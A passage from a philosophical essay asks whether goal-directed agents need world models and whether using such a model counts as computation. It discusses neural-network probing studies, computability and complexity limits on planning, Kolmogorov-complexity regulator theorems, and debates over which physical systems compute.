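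Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out the distance. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

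They also tested Othello networks on small invented tasks in which the answer depended only on the board. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the type Li and colleagues used scored 0.70, while a network with no Othello training scored 0.71. The trained network was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. Although the trained network could predict legal moves very well, this had not prepared it to learn other facts about the board.

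Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks distinguish boards mainly by which moves are legal. When they trained networks to reproduce the whole board, the resulting boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. This fits the theorems about memory, which show that an agent needs to keep only the distinctions its tasks depend on. It also reduces the conflict with the earlier Othello results, because a network can hold most of the board and use it to find legal moves without drawing on it when learning something new. Similarly, Spence and Lippitt's thirsty rats walked past food and later made no use of it.

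Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit network. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were next to each other, and did so poorly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions the network received as input.

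A linear probe could read the force almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.999) from a network given only the last two positions. From a network given the last hundred, it could read the force less well (about 0.9), but it could read the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (about 0.998). The first network had something like Newton's account of planetary motion, while the second, which made more accurate predictions, had something like that of Johannes Kepler, who described the orbits as ellipses before anyone could explain them.

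Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model, which should also capture the mechanism. This definition is stricter than most. An ellipse is enough to predict where an undisturbed planet will go, but not what would happen if a second star passed by. Their evidence also comes from decoding, so it does not show that either network would learn Newton's law in Vafa and colleagues' transfer test.

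### Lookup tables of shallow circuits

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a March 2026 essay, argues that large language models can be highly capable without having much of an agent's internal structure. On this view, a model contains an enormous number of small procedures, or circuits, each only a few steps long. The model selects circuits that suit the problem and combines their results. The essay notes that language models often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to work out a new one. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* lists the essay among attempts to decide whether systems that behave like agents must be built like agents.

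Such a collection is not strictly a lookup table, because it doesn't store a response for every input, so the argument from size doesn't rule it out. A thousand circuits that can follow one another in any order give 10¹⁵ sequences of five, so a fairly small store can cover a huge range of situations.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes a version of the idea that concerns only behaviour. It predicts that a language model can do a task if its training included similar enough ones, and fails otherwise. The rarity of a task should therefore affect language models' performance more than people's. One test is to compare performance at chess with performance at a version with slightly different rules. But this would not show what is inside the language model, since a planner with an inaccurate model of the new rules would also play badly.

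The essay's author accepts that the picture is incomplete, because many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which lets them carry out far more steps in sequence than any single circuit could. Readers raised other objections. One pointed out that each step in a language model can use the internal results of earlier steps as well as the words they produced. Another noted that shallow circuits can in principle combine into almost any program, including one that plans.

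The same reader added that many shallow circuits could together encode a world model. If so, finding that a network consists of such circuits would not show that it lacks one. It would matter more whether the circuits draw on a shared record of the situation or each respond to their own cues. Chawla and colleagues' method could help decide this. If researchers alter a record found in one task and the model's behaviour in a different task changes to match, the circuits for both tasks probably use the same record.

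## How much computability theory the claim needs

The Sokoban network is good evidence that an agent can use part of a transition function to choose its actions. Computationalists also claim that using a model in this way is computation. Much of the mathematical theory of computation, which Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and other logicians developed in the 1930s, is about what machines could do with unlimited time and memory. No animal has either, so the computationalists' claim may not depend on that part of the theory.

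A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. It follows a finite list of instructions, such as "in state 3, if the square holds a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". A function is computable if some Turing machine can work out its value for every input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that logicians proposed several quite different definitions of computability, which all turned out to cover the same functions. This supports the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine from a description of it. Modern computers are universal, except that their memory is limited.

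Most functions are not computable. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose some program could always determine this correctly. Someone could then write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code and does the opposite of what the first predicts. The prediction would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist.

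### Three things "needs computation" could mean

The claim that goal-directed behaviour needs computation might mean that *the behaviour is a computable function*. This is true of every agent with a finite lifetime and a finite number of distinguishable readings and actions, because its policy is a finite list of histories and responses, which a Turing machine can hold in its instructions. Storing the list might take more atoms than the Earth has, as the arithmetic on lookup tables showed, but computability theory ignores size. Under the same limits, an agent that always did the worst possible thing would also have a computable policy.

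Even the halting problem is computable for programs of up to a hundred characters. There are finitely many such programs, and each either halts or doesn't, so a correct list of answers exists even if nobody can work it out. Any finite policy is computable for the same reason, so we can't infer from its computability how the agent arrives at its actions.

A much stronger claim is that *the agent is a general-purpose computer*. A person with enough paper and time comes close, because people can follow any program step by step, but thermostats and bacteria can't do this. The simulated agents that learned which smell went with food had as few as three neurons, and their circuits worked as finite-state machines, which cannot run arbitrary programs. So the claim is false of much goal-directed behaviour in the broad sense.

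Gallistel and King compare the ant's memory to a computer's, but their argument is about organisation rather than computability, so it is not a version of this claim. Any device with limited memory is formally a finite-state machine. An ant that records its position in 15 bits has 32,768 possible memory states. It could in principle have a separate instruction for every step from every state, or it could store two numbers and update them with one rule. Both designs compute the same function. Gallistel and King argue that the second is far more economical and makes the stored position available for other uses.

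The remaining possibility is that *the agent changes information-bearing states by rule*, which is closest to what computationalists usually mean. This claim is neither trivially true nor obviously false, but it requires an account of which physical systems follow rules in the relevant sense, and Turing's theory does not provide one.

### Regulation and the length of programs

One attempt to repair Conant and Ashby's theorem does use the theory of computation. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short program can print them. So do the first million digits of π, although they look random. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits,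 because the shortest way to produce it is to list the results.

Entropy requires a probability distribution, but Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object, such as the record of one night's temperatures. It also allows a definition of shared information between two objects, here a world *W* and a regulator *R*:

*M*(*W* : *R*) = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*)

For example, suppose the shortest description of a house and its weather takes 1,000 bits and that of its heating controller takes 300. If the shortest description of both together takes 1,100 bits, the controller and its world share 200 bits. Ruffini says a regulator contains a model of its world if this shared information is above zero, allowing for small technical corrections.

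His definition of a good regulator compares what happens with the regulator on and off. If *x* is the record of the outcome with the regulator on, and *y* is the record with it off, the regulator is good if the gap

*Δ* = *K*(*y*) − *K*(*x*)

is above zero. A house whose temperature stays near 20 °C has a simpler record than one that drifts with the weather. As in Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator can be good in this sense and still miss its target, since a house that stays at 5 °C all winter also has a simple record.

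Ruffini assumes that the world and the regulator are deterministic programs that interact for a fixed number of steps, with no noise from outside. Before seeing the record, he gives each program a probability that halves with every extra bit of length. He then proves that, for some constant *C*,

*P*(*W*, *R* | *x*) ≤ *C* · 2^(*M*(*W* : *R*) − *Δ*)

The proof starts from the fact that running the world with the regulator off produces *y*, so the world's program must be at least about *K*(*y*) bits long. If the regulator shares little information with the world, the program for both together must also be at least about that long. But *x* is simple enough that a much shorter program could have produced it. Each bit beyond that shorter length halves the probability that this particular pair produced *x*.

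Ruffini concludes that the shared information is very unlikely to fall far short of *Δ*, with a probability that halves for each missing bit. This does not follow, because the proof limits the probability of each pair separately and there may be a vast number of pairs. Suppose a machine prints 1,000 random-looking binary digits when a switch is up and 1,000 zeros when it is down, and the regulator holds the switch down. *Δ* is close to 1,000 bits, but *M* can be only a few bits, since a regulator cannot share more information than it contains. Any one machine of this kind has a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, one for each sequence of digits, so getting one of them is not at all unlikely.

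Holding the switch down works, as tilting the tray did, because the world makes a simple action effective. The regulator does fit one fact about the machine, which way the switch works, but the size of the gap does not measure this fit.

Kolmogorov complexity is also not computable. If a program could calculate it, a slightly longer one could search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print it. That program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Ruffini proposes estimating *Δ* with ordinary file-compression software. Compression gives only upper limits on complexity, so the difference between two such estimates can be too large or too small. For instance, a short program can generate the digits of π, but most compressors would detect no pattern in them.

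Ruffini applies his definition to an on-off thermostat. The thermostat has no integrator and lets the temperature swing around its target, so it does not meet the conditions of the internal model principle. It still makes the temperature record more regular, and he describes its policy as a very compressed model of the room, the heater and the slowly changing weather. He adds that the regulator only behaves *as if* it were minimising complexity and need not contain a separate planner. So even if the theorem supported all his conclusions, it would be about what a policy encodes, not how the agent uses the encoded information.

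### Planning problems that no program can solve

Computability theory also sets limits on ideal planning. Suppose a robot without sensors can press a red or a blue button on a machine, and is given the probability that each press will move the machine from one state to another. Its task is to determine whether some sequence of presses would leave the machine in a certain state with a probability above one half. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no program can answer every question of this kind.

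The robot can calculate the result of any particular sequence. If a good enough sequence exists, it will eventually find one by trying all the sequences of one press, then two, then three, and so on. But if none exists, it may search forever, and there is no general method for deciding when to stop.

The difficulty comes from combining poor information with unlimited time. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, planning is much easier when the agent always sees the current state and has a complete list of states and transitions. A program can then find a plan in time that grows only moderately with the length of the list. Limiting the number of presses also makes the robot's question answerable in principle, because there are then finitely many sequences to check. But with a limit of 100 presses, a robot that checked a billion sequences a second would take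 about 40 trillion years to check all the 100-press sequences.

AIXI, an ideal agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every computable way its environment might work, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No algorithm can do this exactly, because it would have to solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program eventually stops.

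Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even *limit computable*. An agent is limit computable if a program can find its choices by revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. AIXI fails partly because two actions may be equal in value, or may differ by less than the program can yet detect. Leike and Hutter also showed that an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem and is limit computable. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) classifies even this near-optimal version as at least as hard to compute as the halting problem, so no program can always work out its choice and then stop.

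AIXI chooses actions by predicting their outcomes, more thoroughly than any real agent could, but no Turing machine can carry out its policy. A mathematically defined agent can therefore use a model to choose without being computable. Real agents that use models must do something less ambitious, such as considering fewer possibilities or looking only a few steps ahead.

None of this suggests that animals can do things computers cannot. A rat and a program can both find a route to food without being able to prove that no better route exists.

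### Limits of time and memory

For real agents, how long a calculation takes matters more than whether a machine with unlimited time could finish it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues that efficiency is more than a practical matter and bears on questions such as whether the mind is a computer. For example, Block's conversation machine, which uses a table of conversations, could compute the same function as a compact program, and the clearest difference between them is the resources they need.

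A taxi driver with several stops to make faces a similar difficulty. Finding the shortest route between two addresses is fairly easy, even in a large city. But five stops can come in 120 different orders, ten in about 3.6 million, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would take about 77 years to check all the orders for twenty stops. Cleverer methods are faster, but the work they need to guarantee the best order also grows very quickly. A driver might therefore have an accurate model of London's streets and still not have time to work out the best route from it.

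In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, van Rooij (2008) develops this into a constraint on theories of the mind. If people compute some function according to a theory, they must be able to compute it with the time and memory they have. Many researchers interpret this as a requirement for polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Van Rooij thinks the polynomial-time requirement may rule out true theories.

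The number of orders in which the taxi driver can make his stops depends on the number of stops, not on the number of streets in London. If he rarely has more than four or five stops, he can find the best order by checking each one, even though the general problem is very hard. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if its difficulty grows quickly only with some quantity that can stay small. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews research on how people learn categories, understand language and reason about others. In several cases, people's abilities violate the polynomial-time rule but satisfy this looser one. But in one case of social reasoning, the tasks that people found hard were not the ones classified as hard under the theory.

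A defender of simple mechanisms might reply that people only behave *as if* they do these calculations. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, point out that whether this reply works depends on what "as if" means. If an agent gives the best answer in every case, whatever process produces its answers solves the hard problem, so limits of time and memory apply to that process too. This difficulty doesn't arise if the agent gives good answers only in familiar cases, but then the calculation describes the agent's behaviour only approximately.

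These limits therefore apply to theories on every side of the dispute. In 2012 van Rooij and others argued that theories based on rules of thumb or dynamical systems also become intractable when researchers extend them from toy problems to realistic ones. The fielder's cancelling rule takes little computation because it does only one job. An account of how people choose the right rule for every job could be as computationally demanding as an account of planning.

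### A rock that runs a thermostat's program

We still need to know which physical systems compute. One early answer, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, was that a system performs a computation if we can match its physical states to the computation's states so that the two follow the same sequence. He later argued that almost anything passes this test.

Suppose a thermostat is on for two minutes and then off for two, while a rock in the sun warms from 10 to 11, 12 and then 13 °C. If we call the two lower temperatures "on" and the two higher ones "off", the rock goes through the same sequence as the thermostat. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so we can label its successive states however we like. Putnam generalised the example this way in 1988 and concluded that a rock implements every finite-state machine that takes no input. John Searle similarly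 claimed that the wall behind him was running the word-processing program WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it would match the program's steps.

If falling asleep, rusting and rolling downhill also count as computation, then the claim that using a model is computation is true but uninformative.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that a computation also fixes what the system *would* do in other circumstances. If someone had opened a window, the thermostat would have stayed on longer. The rock would have kept warming, so it does not implement the thermostat's program.

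Chalmers accepts that this requirement is not enough for machines without input. A clock goes reliably through a sequence of states, and a mark scratched on a rock works like a dial because it doesn't change. We can give each dial setting its own sequence of labels, until the labels cover everything the machine could do. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every machine without input. He concludes that such machines are far too simple to describe a mind.

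Machines with input create a subtler problem. Suppose one device prints zero whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints zero. If the simpler device has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, we can label its states so that it counts as testing for primes. Chalmers solves this by describing a computation's state as a set of parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the device, and the regions must affect one another as the computation requires. Very few objects meet these conditions for a complicated program.

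This condition also distinguishes the two players of noughts and crosses. The player that searches must have parts that stand for the squares of an imagined board and change with each imagined move. The player with the table has no such parts, so the two can perform different computations even though they give the same replies.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) presents a weaker form of the argument, in which any open system, over a limited time, goes through the same sequence as one particular run of a program. Whatever this means for theories of consciousness, it has little force here, because goal-directed behaviour has to succeed when circumstances vary, and a single run cannot show that it would. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* adds that the same method could match the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the steps of any program. The numbers contribute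 nothing, since the person who makes the match has simply listed the steps.

### What a computing mechanism has to do

Even on Chalmers's account, every physical system performs some computation, if only a trivial one. Gualtiero Piccinini wants a stricter account that distinguishes calculators from rocks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions and whose overall function is to process certain states by a rule. The rule must depend on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. An abacus can have beads of wood or glass, and an electronic circuit can do the same sums. A stomach also has a function and works in regular ways, but it has to break down actual food, so digestion is not computation.

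A mechanism with a function can also fail to perform it. If a damaged calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, we say that it has added wrongly. On an account that mentions only causes, it has correctly computed some other mathematical function. A rock cannot compute wrongly, because it does not have the function of computing anything.

In 2024 Neal Anderson and Piccinini proposed a further test. From every physical state that we match to a computational state, we must be able to learn exactly as much about what the computation will do as we can from the computational state itself. The rock fails because we can tell from its temperature how far it is through the whole sequence, which we can't tell from the computational state "on". Kersten (2026) notes in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation* that the difference between computers and rocks is harder to justify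 than it seems.

On Piccinini's account, the desert ant's path integration is a good candidate for computation. Natural selection gave the ant's circuit its function, and an electronic circuit could add the same vectors. The account includes analogue computation, which processes continuous quantities, so path integration can qualify even though the ant's total is unlike a string of digits. The account also distinguishes errors in the input from errors in the computation. The ants on stilts presumably added misleading stride counts correctly, while an ant with a damaged circuit would add incorrectly.

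Piccinini does not require the states to represent anything. Fodor did, holding that there is "no computation without representation". But according to the encyclopedia, computer science does not seem to need this condition, since a machine can rearrange letters that mean nothing. If Piccinini is right, basic minds could compute even if, as Hutto and Myin hold, they lack content.

But an account of computation that includes the ant may also include very simple devices, such as a thermostat. Its on-off signal could be electrical or mechanical, and passing that signal on by rule is part of its function. So a system can compute without using a world model, and evidence of computation is not evidence of a model.

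### Are organisms beyond computation?

Some biologists and philosophers argue that living things are not computational. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen based his case on how organisms make themselves. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (Stepney, 2025) quotes his 1991 definition, under which a physical system is an organism if and only if it is "closed to efficient causation". The efficient cause of a thing is whatever makes it, as a sculptor makes a statue. A cell makes the enzymes that build it, whereas a factory robot has a maker outside itself.

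Rosen represented this as a loop, which *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* describes. Enzymes turn nutrients into the cell's products, a replacement process turns some of the products into new enzymes, and the system also produces the replacement process. Rosen argued that in a machine, including a computer running a program, such a chain of production always leads to something outside the machine. He concluded that no computer model could capture an organism completely.

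Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, say that few dispute the loop, since organisms clearly make their own catalysts. The dispute is over whether the loop prevents simulation. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, argue that it does not, and write the loop in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express exactly the functions Turing machines can compute. *An expression of closure to efficient causation in terms of lambda-calculus* concludes that there is no obstacle in principle to simulating it. Circularity is not in itself a problem for computers, since programmers have long written programs that print their own complete text.

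In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) consider such refutations inconclusive. They object that Mossio and colleagues changed Rosen's equations and allowed computations that never end. They argue that if every computation had to end, checking whether an arbitrary loop closes would run into the halting problem.

The objection about the equations may be fair, but the one about halting is weak. The program that controls a lift is also meant to run indefinitely, and computers can run it. The halting problem only rules out a general method for predicting which programs will stop.

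Enactivists also cannot easily rely on Rosen's argument. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, points out that it assumes we can model living systems without reference to time or to what they are made of, and that enactivists reject both assumptions. Rubin and colleagues associate Rosen with the claim that no algorithm can produce an organism's behaviour, and enactivists mainly with the separate claim that computation cannot *explain* meaning and autonomy. This second claim could be true even if a computer could simulate every organism perfectly.

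### Picking out what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, start from a different problem: how an organism finds what is relevant. An algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already specified the possible states and actions. An organism lives in a "large world", where nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, so it has to pick out what is relevant before it can apply any rule. If it used another rule to do this, that rule would need its own list of things to consider, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that finding what is relevant cannot be an algorithmic process.

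They are right that planning needs a prior choice of what to include. A model of London for taxi drivers includes one-way streets but not the colour of front doors, and that choice did not come from a calculation inside the model. But the regress is a problem for any limited agent, computational or not. Organisms stop it somewhere, and in simple cases it is easy to see where. *E. coli* has only a few types of receptor, so natural selection has already fixed which chemicals it can respond to. A program can also start with fixed inputs and learn from experience which to ignore.

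Jaeger and colleagues could reply that this only puts the program back in a small world, while evolution keeps producing new ways for things to matter. That may be a good reason to doubt that anyone could list all of evolution's possibilities in advance, but it is a weaker argument about what a particular bacterium or ant does in its lifetime with the senses it already has. Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but those theorems concern what a formal system can prove and do not by themselves limit which physical processes a computer can simulate.

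They accept internal models but deny that having or using one makes an organism a computer, so their position doesn't fit any of the usual sides. They say that even bacteria have "predictive internal models", by which they mean inherited habits that suit the likely results of an action. This is close to the claim that a policy encodes how the environment works.

They are also right that a system we can simulate need not compute. A weather program can simulate a storm, but the storm doesn't calculate anything, just as Fodor's planets don't calculate their orbits. Conversely, even if Rosen were right that no program can capture a whole organism, parts of it could still compute. People can do long division whether or not a computer could simulate their metabolism. To find out whether an ant computes its way home, researchers need to study the circuit that keeps its home vector, because an answer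 about living things in general would not settle the question.

Jaeger and colleagues add that "computation" originally meant a routine that a person carried out with pencil and paper, and that applying it to brains therefore confuses a model with the thing itself. But words for human activities and inventions often turn out to apply to nature too, as "pump" did when people discovered that the heart is one.

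### Which claims depend on the theory

The claim that successful action depends on information about the environment needs no computability theory. Mutual information is defined in terms of probabilities, and the Touchette–Lloyd bound holds whether the controller is a computer, a bacterium or a bent strip of metal.

The claim that a policy encodes how the environment works needs probability and control theory. Richens and colleagues' proof refers to the agent's choices and success rate, and would also apply to an agent that no Turing machine could imitate. Kolmogorov complexity can measure how much information a single policy shares with a single world, but Ruffini's theorem does not show that this measure reliably indicates what a successful regulator contains.

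Whether an agent uses a model to choose depends on the internal causes of its choices, and the best evidence comes from altering those causes and observing what the agent does. Computational complexity theory can rule out some proposals without an experiment. For example, a large maze may have too many routes for a rat to compare them all.

Only the claim that using the model is computation needs a theory of computation. It mainly needs an account, like Piccinini's, of which physical mechanisms compute. On that account, the claim is probably true of the ant's vector addition and of a planner that works through possible moves. Neither has to be a universal machine for the claim to hold, and a proof that their behaviour is Turing-computable would not support it.
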